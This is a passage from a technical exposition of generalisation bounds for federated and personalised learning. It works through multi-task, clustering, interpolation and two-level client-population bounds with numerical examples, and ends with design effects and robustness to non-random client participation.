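If the loss is half the squared error and two equally common coefficient vectors are a distance Δ apart, the best single model lies halfway between them and has an additional risk of $\nu^2\Delta^2/8$, which more data does not remove. For p = 784 and N = 60,000, the heterogeneity term in the excess risk is about $0.013\,\nu^2\Delta^2$ before constants, roughly a tenth of that additional risk, so most of the harm from disagreement again comes from loss that the best single model cannot avoid.

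A client deciding whether to join has to weigh that drawback against the benefit of more data. *Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) makes this comparison for models whose predictions feed into an optimisation problem. The joint guarantee is tighter for client j when pooling reduces statistical error by more than a penalty for the mismatch between the client's objective and the mixture's. In the linear example, pooling lowers the bound on the gap from 0.87 to 0.087, so the joint guarantee can be tighter even with a considerable mismatch. Because both guarantees are upper bounds, a client with the tighter joint guarantee may still get a better model by training alone.

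## Bounds for personalised and multi-task models

Personalised federated learning is a middle option between training one joint model and having each client train alone. Each client gets its own model, and the clients learn together only what their models have in common. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a phone keyboard. After "I live in the state of", a single model suggests the same state to everyone, which is wrong for most users. The 100 clients who disagree about "keep" and "delete" have the same problem, and two models, one for each group, would solve it.

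Personalised federated learning is known in learning theory as multi-task learning, with each client as one task. Most of the theory is older than federated learning, but it still applies because a bound over a whole model class depends on which models the learner could return, not on where the data are stored during training.

### Multi-task Rademacher complexity

Let client k use the model $w_k$, and let V be the set of lists $(w_1,\dots,w_K)$ that the learner could return. The coin-tossing test now searches over whole lists:

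$$\mathfrak R_V=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{(w_1,\dots,w_K)\in V}\frac1{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^K\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_{k,i}\,\ell(w_k,z_{k,i})\Big].$$

The proof for a fixed set of clients carries over almost unchanged, because at no point do two clients need to have the same model. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every list in V and losses between 0 and 1,

$$\frac1K\sum_k L_k(w_k)\le\frac1K\sum_k\hat L_k(w_k)+2\,\mathfrak R_V+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2Kn}} .$$

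*Learning an Explicit Hyperparameter Prediction Function Conditioned on Tasks* (2021) has a version of its bound for unequal sample sizes that still gives every task the weight 1/K, so skewness affects the bound again. If half of the 100 clients hold 1,100 examples each and the other half hold 100 each, the skewness of equal weights is 3.3, and the effective sample size drops from 60,000 to about 18,000.

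The complexity term $\mathfrak R_V$ depends on which lists of models V allows. If all clients must use the same model, $\mathfrak R_V$ is the complexity of one model on the pooled data, which is at most 0.04 for linear predictors with norm product 10. If V contains every possible list, each client's model can be chosen separately, so the supremum splits into K separate ones and $\mathfrak R_V$ is the average complexity of a client that trains alone, for which the bound is 0.41. The confidence term is still 0.005 instead of 0.05, but only because the theorem applies to the average over 100 clients and not to any one of them.

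Some papers on multi-task networks use a slightly different complexity measure. *Operator-Based Generalization Bound for Deep Learning* (Nicosia and Pardalos, 2025) uses a vector-valued Rademacher complexity with a random sign for every output on every example, which suits problems where all tasks share the same inputs. Federated clients have their own inputs, so the complexity used here has one random sign per example.

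### The cost of a shared representation

The usual compromise between these extremes is a shared representation. Client k's model is $f_k(h(x))$, where the shared function $h$ turns an input into a few features and the client's own function $f_k$ turns those features into a prediction. In a neural network, $h$ could be all the layers except the last.

Suppose h has b parameters and each $f_k$ has a. As a rule of thumb, the gap is about the square root of the number of free parameters divided by the number of examples. A list of K models has b + Ka free parameters and Kn examples, so the rule gives

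$$\sqrt{\frac{b+Ka}{Kn}}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{b}{Kn}}+\sqrt{\frac an}.$$

Multi-task bounds typically have this form. The shared term $\sqrt{b/(Kn)}$ shrinks as the total number of examples grows, while the private term $\sqrt{a/n}$ shrinks only as the number of examples per client grows.

With 1,000 shared and 10 private parameters in the running example, the shared and private terms are each $\sqrt{1/60}$, or about 0.13. A client that trains alone has to fit all 1,010 parameters to 600 examples, which gives about 1.3. With 10,000 clients instead of 100, the shared term would fall to 0.013, but the private term would still be 0.13.

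For binary classifiers, VC dimension makes the rule precise. Let D be the largest number of examples, spread over the clients, that the lists in V can label in every possible way. Sauer's and Massart's lemmas then give

$$2\,\mathfrak R_V\le\sqrt{\frac{2D\ln(eKn/D)}{Kn}} .$$

If D equals the parameter count, 2,000, this comes to 0.54. That is three times the 0.18 that the rule gives before the split into two terms, but it is not vacuous.

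The bound applies to the gap averaged across clients. With 100 clients, an average gap of 0.26 is compatible with a gap of 1 for 26 clients and 0 for the other 74.

### From Baxter to Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes

The two-part form goes back to *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which first appeared in 2000. Baxter's learner is given a family of model classes, from which it picks one class for all tasks and then one model from that class for each task. In handwriting recognition, for example, a preprocessing step that removes small rotations helps with recognising A and also with recognising B, so it makes sense to learn that step from all the characters together.

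For any such family, Baxter proves that the upper bound on the number of examples needed per task never rises with the number of tasks K, and at best falls like 1/K. For neural-network features, the number is of order a + b/K at a fixed accuracy, where b is zero if the tasks share nothing, so more tasks do not help, and a is zero if there are no private parameters, so the number falls like 1/K. Baxter also proves a lower bound for binary classifiers that matches the general upper bound up to constants and a logarithmic factor, so the improvement is not just an artefact of the upper bound.

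The constants in Baxter's explicit formula are large. With a dimension of 20 per client (a + b/K in the running example), the formula requires about 1.9 million examples per client for a gap of 0.1 at δ = 0.05, but each client has 600.

Baxter's proofs use covering numbers, which count the models needed to approximate a whole class. *Bounds for Linear Multi-Task Learning* (Maurer, 2006) replaced parameter counts with norms and margins for linear classifiers that share a linear preprocessing step, so its bounds do not depend on the input dimension. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) extended this approach to nonlinear features and removed some of Baxter's logarithmic factors.

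Their theorem compares the trained models with the best list in V. For private functions that change by at most 1 when the features move by 1, the average excess risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$c_1\frac{G}{Kn}+c_2\frac{Q\,S}{n\sqrt K}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{Kn}} .$$

Here G is the Gaussian average of the representations, which is like Rademacher complexity but uses normal random variables instead of random signs and is not divided by the sample size. S is the maximum length of the vector of all features of all examples, and Q measures how well a private function can fit noise. For many classes, G and S both grow like $\sqrt{Kn}$, so the shared term is of order $1/\sqrt{Kn}$ and the private term is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem does not specify the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so we cannot compute a numerical bound for the running example.

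The proof shows why extra clients do not reduce the private functions' term in the bound. It treats the features of all $Kn$ examples as one long vector. A chain rule for Gaussian averages then splits the complexity of the whole model into the complexity of the set of such vectors, plus the size of that set times the ability of the private functions to fit noise. The proof uses normal variables because no such rule exists for coin tosses. The $K$ private functions can each fit noise independently, which contributes a factor of $\sqrt K$, and the size of the set contributes $\sqrt{Kn}$ because each vector covers $Kn$ examples. Their product is $K\sqrt n$, and dividing by $Kn$ leaves $1/\sqrt n$.

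An intermediate step of the proof bounds the gap for every representation and every list of private functions. This is useful because the training problem is often non-convex, so an optimiser may not find the best list.

### When the shared features do not help

More clients always reduce the shared cost in these bounds, but the private cost that remains may be no lower than the cost of training alone. Maurer and colleagues work this out for linear features. Suppose inputs have length 1, there are m shared features, and private weight vectors have length at most B. With very many clients, the bound is of order

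$$B\sqrt{\frac{m}{p_{\text{eff}}\,n}},$$

compared with $B/\sqrt n$ for a client alone. The effective dimension $p_{\text{eff}}$ is the mean squared length of the inputs divided by the largest share of it that lies along any one direction. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in 784 dimensions, $p_{\text{eff}}$ is 784, and ten shared features reduce the bound by a factor of about nine. If one direction accounts for a tenth of the squared length, $p_{\text{eff}}$ is 10 and the advantage disappears, however many clients take part.

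To keep the training error low, B has to grow roughly like the square root of the dimension, which cancels the apparent gain from high dimension. Having very many clients can remove the burden of high dimension.

They tested this on artificial data in 50 dimensions, with up to 150 tasks and up to 150 examples per task. Each task was to find which side of a plane a point lies on, and the true solutions of all tasks lay in a common subspace of two or five dimensions. With many tasks, joint training came close to the right subspace even from small samples, and it beat separate training in that setting. The gain shrank a little when the model used five features but only two were needed, and much more when it used two but five were needed, although joint training still did better with many tasks and small samples.

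The theory predicts the shape of that region but not its scale. To plot where the theorem guarantees an advantage on new tasks, Maurer and colleagues had to consider up to 10¹¹ tasks and 10⁵ examples per task, in 10⁵ dimensions.

### Local and global baselines

Mansour and colleagues start from the two models that a client could use without personalisation. If the model class has dimension d, a client that trains alone has an excess risk of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The global model replaces n with N, but the client then pays for the mismatch between its distribution $D_k$ and the pooled distribution U. They measure the mismatch by the discrepancy,

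$$\operatorname{disc}(D_k,U)=\max_{w\in W}\big|L_{D_k}(w)-L_U(w)\big| ,$$

where $L_D(w)$ is the risk of w on distribution D. This is better suited to the problem than the ℓ₁ distance. Two writers whose images never match pixel for pixel still have zero discrepancy if every model in the class has the same risk on both.

The global model's excess risk on client k is at most of order $\sqrt{d/N}+2\operatorname{disc}(D_k,U)$. Mansour and colleagues print the discrepancy without the 2, but it appears twice in the argument, once for the trained model and once for the client's best model. The keep-or-delete example shows that the 2 is necessary. If 51 of the 100 clients want "delete", the global model always answers "delete". The discrepancy for a "keep" client is then only 0.51, but its error rate is 100% with the global model and would be 0% with its own.

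For d = 100, and ignoring constants, the statistical terms are 0.41 for the lone client and 0.04 for the global model. The global model has the better guarantee if the discrepancy is below about 0.18.

### Clustering clients

One of their three approaches is to train q models, with $1<q<K$, and let each client use whichever suits it best. The algorithm, HypCluster, alternates between assigning clients to the model with the lowest loss on their data and training each model on its own clients. For equal sample sizes, the bound on the average gap is

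$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(2q/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{dq}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d}} .$$

The left-hand term accounts for the choice of a cluster for every client. A union bound over the $q^K$ possible choices adds $K\ln q$ to the logarithm. For two clusters and δ = 0.05, the printed formula gives 0.17, but McDiarmid's inequality with its usual constant gives only 0.025, so letting clients choose adds little to the bound.

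Training q models instead of one raises the bound on the generalisation gap. For d = 1,000 and clusters of equal size, the VC calculation used earlier gives 0.41 for one model, 0.54 for two, 0.70 for four and 0.96 for ten. But each client's distribution is closer to that of its cluster, so the discrepancy falls. In the keep-or-delete example, two clusters remove the discrepancy, so adding more would only raise the bound.

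Mansour and colleagues also ran the method on artificial data from 100 clients in four groups. The test loss fell from 3.4 with one cluster to 2.7 with four, and a fifth cluster did not lower it further.

### Interpolating data

In data interpolation, client k minimises $\lambda\hat L_k(w)+(1-\lambda)\hat L_C(w)$, where C is the pooled data or the data of its cluster. Mansour and colleagues take their bound from earlier work on domain adaptation. The excess on the weighted objective is of order

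$$\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)}\;\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{N_C}} ,$$

with $N_C$ for the number of examples in C. A small λ costs little precision. With n = 600, $N_C$ = 60,000 and λ = 0.1, the effective sample size is still about 33,000, and at λ = 0.5 it is about 2,400.

However, the client cares about its own risk, not the weighted objective. Bounding the client's risk instead adds $2(1-\lambda)\operatorname{disc}(D_k,C)$, so at λ = 0.1 the mismatch term is still nine tenths of its value at λ = 0. When C is very large, the total is roughly $\lambda\sqrt{d/n}+2(1-\lambda)\operatorname{disc}(D_k,C)$. This is linear in λ, so the bound is almost always smallest when the client uses only the pooled data (λ = 0) or only its own data (λ = 1), not a blend. If blending works better than both in practice, the reason must be something this worst-case bound leaves out.

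The algorithm, Dapper, is also difficult to use in practice because it sends each client a random sample of the pooled data, which federated learning is designed to avoid. Mansour and colleagues suggest sending summary statistics, synthetic examples or public data instead. Their proof that Dapper reaches the desired training accuracy requires a strongly convex loss, which rules out ordinary neural networks.

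### Interpolating models

Model interpolation averages predictions instead of data. Client k uses $(1-\lambda_k)h_c+\lambda_k h_k$, where $h_c$ is a central model from a class of dimension $d_c$ and $h_k$ is a local model from a class of dimension $d_l$. For a loss that changes by at most 1 when the prediction changes by 1, the excess risk is at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{d_c}{N}\ln\frac{eN}{d_c}}+2\sqrt{\frac{d_l}{n}\ln\frac{eN}{d_l}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}} .$$

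This is the shared-representation bound with the central model as the shared part. Dimensions of 1,000 and 10 again give 0.13 for each part, ignoring constants and logarithms. A larger local class can correct more of the central model's mistakes, but each client has only its own examples to fit it.

The proof does not account for each $\lambda_k$ being a private parameter. Including it adds a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, which has little effect on the bound unless the local class is trivial.

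Training the central and local models separately can give worse results than training them together. In one of their examples, half of the clients always produce the same value and the other half produce all values equally often. Each local model can output only a single value, which is ideal for the predictable clients. A central model trained on all clients learns a mixture that suits neither half. In joint training, the predictable clients use their local models, so the central model can specialise in the others. Their algorithm, Mapper, therefore trains the central and local models jointly.

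### What personalisation achieved on handwriting

The main experiment used EMNIST, which contains handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,400 writers. Mansour and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 2,500 of the writers and compared the approaches with simple fine-tuning, where each client keeps training the finished model on its own data. The table gives test accuracy for the writers who took part.

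| Starting model | No further step | Fine-tuning | Data interpolation | Model interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.3% | 90.0% | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Agnostic objective | 84.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| Two clusters | 89.1% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.1% |

Clustering raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points over FedAvg, but most of that advantage disappeared once each client adapted its model. The accuracies of the nine adapted versions differ by at most 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Mansour and colleagues report no significant improvement over fine-tuning, for which they knew of no theoretical guarantee. The experiment therefore supports personalisation, but it does not support choosing a method by its bound.

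Asking for more than two clusters also made no difference, since nearly all clients still ended up in two. This may be because the writers in EMNIST come from two sources, a census and a high school.

Parameter counting gives useless bounds even for this small network, which has about 1.2 million parameters, 7,998 of them in the last layer. If only the last layer were private and each client had 600 examples, the private parameters would add about 3.7 to the bound, and adding clients would not reduce this. PAC-Bayes bounds can be tighter for such networks because they depend on how far training moves the parameters rather than on how many there are.

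### Partly shared representations

In the models so far, every client uses every shared feature. Xu and Qu (2025) drop this assumption in *Representation Retrieval Learning for Heterogeneous Data Integration*. One of their datasets, on Alzheimer's disease, comes from four sources that recorded different combinations of brain scans and gene expression. Many of the measurements correlate positively with cognitive test scores in some sources and negatively in others, so a representation that all sources must use in full would fit poorly.

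In their method, the clients learn a common dictionary of features, and each client's predictor is a linear combination of a few of them. Let $\gamma_j$ be the number of clients that use feature j, and let $\bar\gamma$ be its average over the dictionary. Leaving aside a correction for coefficients that are close to zero, the cost of learning the dictionary is of order

$$\frac1{\sqrt{n\bar\gamma}} .$$

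If every client uses every feature, $\bar\gamma=K$ and the term for the shared parameters scales as $1/\sqrt{Kn}$. If no two clients have a feature in common, $\bar\gamma=1$ and the term has the single-task rate of $1/\sqrt n$. For the 1,000 shared parameters of the running example, the term is 0.13 when all 100 clients use each feature, 0.41 when ten do, and 1.3 when only one does. The term for each client's own coefficients is always of order $1/\sqrt n$, as before.

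Xu and Qu add a penalty to the training objective to favour features that many clients use. If several dictionaries fit the data equally well, the penalty selects the one with the tightest bound. Otherwise, it can force clients to use unsuitable features, which raises the training loss.

*Scalable Federated Learning for Clients with Different Input Image Sizes* (Nitta, Suzuki and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to federated learning. Clients with larger images or more categories use larger parts of one global network, and the smaller models nest inside the larger ones. Each part adds a term to the bound that depends on the data of the clients that use it, weighted by their share of all examples. This weighting can hide a larger gap for a small group of clients. By the rule of thumb, a part with 1,000 parameters that only ten clients use adds about 0.41 to the gap for those ten, but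 only 0.04 to the average over all 100.

### Whether data can show that clients are related

The bounds on the gap hold even for clients that have nothing in common. Maurer and colleagues call the existence of a good shared representation a "hope" rather than an "assumption", because no step of the proof uses it. Baxter likewise notes that if the family of model classes is badly chosen, the error cannot be low, however small the gap. Whether clients are related therefore depends on the model class as well as the clients, because some shared representation h must allow simple private functions to do well on most clients.

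If the personalised models have an average training error of 2% and the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.1, their average risk is at most 12%, whatever the reason for the good fit. A high training error is harder to interpret because the cause could be unrelated clients, noisy labels or poor optimisation.

Checking in advance whether joining would help is much harder for a client. The discrepancy is a maximum over the whole hypothesis class, so an estimate from n examples has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. For d = 100 and n = 600, that is 0.41, which is far too large to tell whether the discrepancy is below 0.18. A client with enough data to measure its discrepancy precisely also has enough to train a good model alone.

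Comparing two finished models takes less data. Mansour and colleagues suggest that clients use held-out examples to choose between different numbers of clusters. By Hoeffding's inequality, a client that holds back 200 of its 600 examples can estimate the error rates of two models to within about 10 percentage points each, with 95% confidence. If all 100 clients do this, they can estimate the two average error rates to within about 1 point. That is enough to confirm that personalisation lowers the average error by 5 points, but a single client cannot confirm a 5-point improvement in its own model this way.

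## Bounds for clients that never took part in training

The bounds so far concern clients whose data went into training. A digit classifier trained on 100 writers will also be used on other people's handwriting, and no theorem can bound its error there without an assumption about how those people relate to the 100. The usual assumption is the two-level model behind $L_{\text{pop}}$, in which the 100 writers and everyone who uses the classifier later are independent draws from the meta-distribution $\mathcal Q$. This model allows writers to differ from each other by any amount, but it doesn't cover new users drawn from a different meta-distribution.

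### The two-level bound

Hu, Li and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Federated Learning*, bound the excess risk on the whole client population. Let ŵ be the model with the lowest training loss and w* the one with the lowest population risk. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the class of losses has VC dimension d (in a version of the definition for real-valued functions), then with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

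$$L_{\text{pop}}(\hat w)-L_{\text{pop}}(w^*)\le c_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{Kn}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2Kn}}+c_2\sqrt{\frac dK}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2K}} .$$

The terms with $Kn$ cover generalisation to new examples from the 100 training clients, and the terms with $K$ cover generalisation to new clients. If the clients' objectives conflict, $L_{\text{pop}}(w^*)$ is high, and the bound does not include it.

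The proof starts from the fact that ŵ has a training loss no higher than that of w*. It can only be worse on the population if the training loss misjudges one of the two models, so

$$L_{\text{pop}}(\hat w)-L_{\text{pop}}(w^*)\le 2\sup_{w\in W}\big|L_{\text{pop}}(w)-L_{\text{part}}(w)\big|+2\sup_{w\in W}\big|L_{\text{part}}(w)-\hat L(w)\big| .$$

The bound for a fixed set of clients already covers the difference between $L_{\text{part}}$ and $\hat L$. For the difference between $L_{\text{pop}}$ and $L_{\text{part}}$, Hu and colleagues treat each client's whole distribution as if it were one example. The "loss" of w on client k is its risk there, $L_k(w)$, and $L_{\text{part}}(w)$ is the average of K independent values with mean $L_{\text{pop}}(w)$. Replacing one client changes this average by at most 1/K, which gives the confidence term. Symmetrisation then swaps clients instead of examples,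 with one coin toss per client, and leaves the complexity

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{w\in W}\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\sigma_k L_k(w)\Big].$$

Since $L_k(w)$ is an average over client k's examples, this is at most the ordinary Rademacher complexity of K examples, one from each client. Those K examples are an IID sample from the pooled population, hence the rate $\sqrt{d/K}$. (The proof doubles both suprema, so the confidence terms should be at least twice what the theorem prints.)

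In the running example, $1/\sqrt{Kn}$ is 0.004 and $1/\sqrt K$ is 0.1. The theorem does not specify $c_1$ and $c_2$, but the earlier calculations can be repeated with $K$ in place of $N$. With 100 clients, the VC bound becomes vacuous at a dimension of 19, rather than about 11,000. For linear predictors with norm product 10, the complexity term is 2 for new clients, compared with 0.08 for new examples. Reducing it to 0.08 would take 60,000 clients.

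A shorter proof treats each client's 600 examples as a single observation. The training loss is then an average of K independent values with mean $L_{\text{pop}}(w)$, and the same steps give a bound that contains only the terms with K. So this kind of analysis gives 100 clients with 600 examples each no better guarantee than 100 clients with one example each.

### Why the client term cannot be removed

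That guarantee is the right one for some populations. Suppose each of 100 writers holds 600 copies of one image, so that every client's distribution is a single point. New data from a participating writer are then identical to that writer's training data, so the out-of-sample gap is zero. The 60,000 examples contain only 100 independent images, so the participation gap is the ordinary generalisation gap for learning from 100 examples.

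Every lower bound for ordinary learning therefore applies with K in place of the sample size. For binary classifiers of VC dimension d, no algorithm can guarantee an excess risk below the order of $\sqrt{d/K}$ on every distribution, so a general two-level bound must contain a term of that order, however large n is.

At the opposite extreme, all clients share one distribution and the participation gap is zero, but the client term in the theorem is as large as before. Handwriting falls somewhere between the extremes because each writer's images vary but share a style. The theorem contains no measure of how close it is to either one. To get a smaller client term, we have to assume more than that clients are drawn at random from $\mathcal Q$.

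### Faster rates under a Bernstein condition

One such assumption concerns models that are nearly as good as the best one. They may make nearly the same predictions as w*, or they may make very different predictions and have a similar risk by coincidence. The coincidental case is harder to learn from, because the two models' losses differ on many examples and the comparison between them is noisy. A Bernstein condition excludes it. If $h_w(x)$ is the prediction of model w, the condition requires constants B and 0 < β ≤ 1 such that, for every w in W,

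$$\mathbb E\big(h_w(x)-h_{w^*}(x)\big)^2\le B\,\big(L_{\text{pop}}(w)-L_{\text{pop}}(w^*)\big)^\beta .$$

The condition means that any model almost as good as the best one must also make almost the same predictions. Predicting a number under squared loss satisfies it with B = β = 1. The best constant prediction is the mean, and a constant that differs from the mean by 0.1 has an excess risk of exactly 0.01. The condition fails in the keep-or-delete example, where the two constant answers have the same risk but disagree on every photo, so no B is large enough.

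To see how the condition speeds up learning, let ε be the excess risk of a model w. If the loss changes smoothly with the prediction, the difference in loss between w and w* has variance of order $\varepsilon^\beta$, and averaging over K clients leaves noise of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon^\beta/K}$. The learner can mistakenly choose w over w* only if this noise is at least as large as ε, so ε is at most of order $K^{-1/(2-\beta)}$. This bound is $1/\sqrt K$ when β is near 0 and 1/K when β = 1.

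Hu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They need one Bernstein condition for the average of the participating clients and another for $\mathcal Q$, since the best model for the 100 clients may not be the best for the population. If both hold with β = 1, the excess risk on the population is of order

$$\frac1{Kn}+\frac1K$$

up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. Earlier results at the rate 1/(Kn) held only in expectation and only for participating clients.

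For the running example, the two parts are 0.000017 and 0.01, instead of 0.004 and 0.1. Both are smaller, but the part for new clients is now 600 times the part for new examples, up from 24 times. The theorem also requires K to be larger than d times a power of ln K, so with 100 clients it applies only to very small model classes.

These theorems assume a bounded loss, which rules out regression with unbounded label noise. Hu and colleagues recover the order $1/\sqrt{Kn}+1/\sqrt K$ when large values are exponentially rare, and a somewhat slower rate for heavier tails. They give explicit constants for linear regression with absolute error. With 100 clients and δ = 0.05, the bound on the participation gap is about 12 times the typical scale of the predictions and labels. Reducing it to a tenth of that scale would take about 1.5 million clients.

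### Experiments with new writers

Hu and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on EMNIST handwriting and kept a fifth of the writers out of training. With 100 examples per client, adding clients lowered the error faster on new writers than on participating ones. They think this matches their theorem well, but with n fixed, both bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt K$. At n = 100, the bound for new clients is eleven times as large, so it falls by more in absolute terms but by the same percentage.

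In another experiment they fixed K at 20 and increased n, and the two errors fell at similar rates. This fits the bound, which predicts that both errors fall by the same amount and the difference between them remains. They explain the result by saying that the two bounds have the same order when K is fixed, which isn't quite right, because $1/\sqrt K$ stays at 0.22 for 20 clients however many examples each one has. Neither experiment tests the size of the bound, which nobody can compute without $c_1$ and $c_2$. Yuan and colleagues measured participation gaps more systematically.

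### The Gaussian location model

In a simple enough model, we can calculate both gaps exactly and compare them with a bound. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, use the Gaussian location model, where every example is a number. Client k has its own mean $\mu_k$, drawn from a normal distribution around a global mean θ with variance $\sigma_1^2$. Its examples are normal around $\mu_k$ with variance $\sigma_2^2$. The trained model ŵ is the average of all examples, so it misses θ by a random amount with variance

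$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{Kn}.$$

With both variances equal to 1 in the running example, the clients contribute 0.01 to the variance of the estimate and the examples contribute 0.000017, for a total of 0.010017. A single example from a random client has variance 2 around θ, so the average of m independent examples, each from a different client, has variance 2/m. This equals 0.010017 when m is about 200. The 60,000 examples therefore estimate θ about as precisely as 200 independent ones would.

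The same number of examples is worth far more when it comes from more clients:

| Clients | Examples per client | Variance of the average | Equivalent independent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,000 | 0.10002 | 20 |
| 100 | 600 | 0.010017 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.0010167 | 1,967 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 0.00011667 | 17,143 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 0.000033 | 60,000 |

With 100 clients, ten examples each are already worth 182 independent ones, and the other 590 per client add only 18 more.

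Under squared loss, the excess risk of ŵ is $(\hat w-\theta)^2$, and its mean is the variance above. With unit variances, this mean is exactly 1/K + 1/(Kn), so the fast rate of Hu and colleagues has the right form here.

Filatrella and colleagues use the absolute error |w − z| instead. Let V be the total variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2$ and Δ the variance of the average. The difference between ŵ and an example from a new client has variance V + Δ. For a training example it has variance V − Δ, because the average contains that example and its client's mean. The mean absolute value of a normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so the expected gap is

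$$\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\Big(\sqrt{V+\Delta}-\sqrt{V-\Delta}\Big).$$

In the running example, the gap is 0.0057, while the expected loss is 1.13. Repeating the calculation for new examples from participating clients splits the gap into a participation gap of 0.0056 and an out-of-sample gap of 0.000009.

Their general bound gives 0.0113, twice the true value. It measures how much the distribution of the trained model shifts once we know which of two candidate clients, or which of two candidate examples, went into training. For losses between 0 and 1, it implies the conditional mutual information bound of Wang and colleagues. One step of the proof treats a client's average loss as no less sensitive to the model than the loss on a single example. They point out that this step is exact when the client's distribution is a single point and loose when it is spread out.

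### Design effect

Survey statisticians met the same problem long before federated learning, because interviewing 20 people in each of 50 villages is cheaper than interviewing 1,000 people scattered over a country. Filatrella and colleagues trace the idea of an effective sample size to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Kish's design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average. For clusters of n examples it is

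$$1+(n-1)\rho,$$

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. In the Gaussian example ρ = ½, so the design effect is 300.5, and dividing 60,000 by it gives 200 again.

The figure of 200 is specific to this example. For a fixed classifier whose error rate averages 3% and varies between clients with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, ρ is 0.031, the design effect is about 20, and the 60,000 examples are equivalent to about 3,100 independent ones. If the classifier has the same error rate on every client, they are equivalent to all 60,000. If each client either accepts all of its answers or rejects all of them, as with "keep" and "delete", they are equivalent to 100.

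Each model has its own effective sample size, and a learner chooses among many models. Filatrella and colleagues describe these variance-based measures as incompatible with modern learning theory, which is based on complexity and information. The design effect is still useful for evaluating a finished model on clients that took no part in its training, because it shows whether to recruit more clients or collect more examples from each.

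### When participation is not random

Everything above assumes that the participating clients are independent draws from $\mathcal Q$, which is doubtful for phones that join only while charging and on wi-fi, mostly at night. According to *Convergence of Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2025), availability also depends on battery level and usage habits, in ways often unknown to the server. Some systems also make clients wait a minimum number of rounds before rejoining, so participation in one round depends on earlier rounds (*Debiasing Federated Learning with Correlated Client Participation*, 2024). Theory often still uses the simpler assumption. For example, in *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (2026), the server picks clients uniformly at random in every round.

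Non-random participation can make clients resemble each other and can make the whole group unrepresentative. Resemblance adds a level to the sampling. Suppose that the 100 clients come from ten regions, ten from each, and that regional means also vary with variance 1. The average now has variance 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.000017, and a single example has variance 3, so the 60,000 examples estimate the mean only as precisely as 27 independent ones would. If the server recruits at one hour of the night and all 100 clients come from one region, the equivalent number is 3. The framework of Filatrella and colleagues covers nested sampling of any depth, as long as every region has the same number of clients. Their bound becomes looser with depth, exceeding the true gap by a factor of about $\sqrt{2L}$ for L levels of equal variance.

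If the clients that take part in training are unrepresentative of the population, adding more clients of the same kind does not correct this. Suppose half of all phones are four times as likely to take part as the other half. The more likely half makes up 80% of participants but 50% of the population. The total variation distance between the participant and population mixes is 0.3, so for losses between 0 and 1, the risk on participants can differ from the risk on the population by up to 0.3.

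If the server knows how available each client is, it can weight clients by the inverse of their availability. *Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* (2023) shows that these weights remove the bias from the training objective. That result concerns training, but the skewness from the agnostic bounds measures how much the weighting reduces the effective sample size. If 80 clients come from the more available half and 20 from the other, giving each half equal weight produces a skewness of 1.56, which reduces the effective sample size from 100 clients to 64.

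### Guarantees for a shifted population

When client availability is unknown, a server can prepare for the worst mix of clients within some distance of the mix it observed. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2024) does this for a trained model. The server sends the model to K clients, and each returns only its average loss. The theorem needs no complexity term because the model is fixed before this evaluation. The K clients should therefore not be the ones that trained it.

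Without any shift, the guarantee limits the proportion of the client population on which the model does badly, which an average would not reveal. With 100 test clients, 600 examples each and δ = 0.05, the formula allows 0.08 for the error in each client's measured loss and 0.20 for the sampling of clients. So if no test client has a measured error above 5%, at most about 20% of the population has a risk above 13%. The 20% depends only on the number of test clients, and would fall to about 2.5% with 10,000 of them.

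To allow for a shift in the client population, the server finds the highest average risk that any reweighting of its test clients can produce within a chosen divergence ε of the original mix. With the chi-squared divergence and ignoring sampling error, this worst average is the observed average plus $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the standard deviation of risk between clients, provided that no weight becomes negative. For example, suppose a classifier has an average error of 3% and a standard deviation of 3 points between clients. If one half of the clients could make up 75% of the real population instead of 50%, ε is 0.25 and the worst average error is 4.5%.

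Reweighting covers only the kinds of clients already among the participants. Najafi and colleagues give the example of people in the mountains, who cannot photograph the sea unless they travel. For new kinds of clients, they use a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data would have to move to turn one population into another. Each test client reports its worst loss when its data move by a given amount, and the server divides a total allowance for movement among the clients in the way that makes the loss largest.

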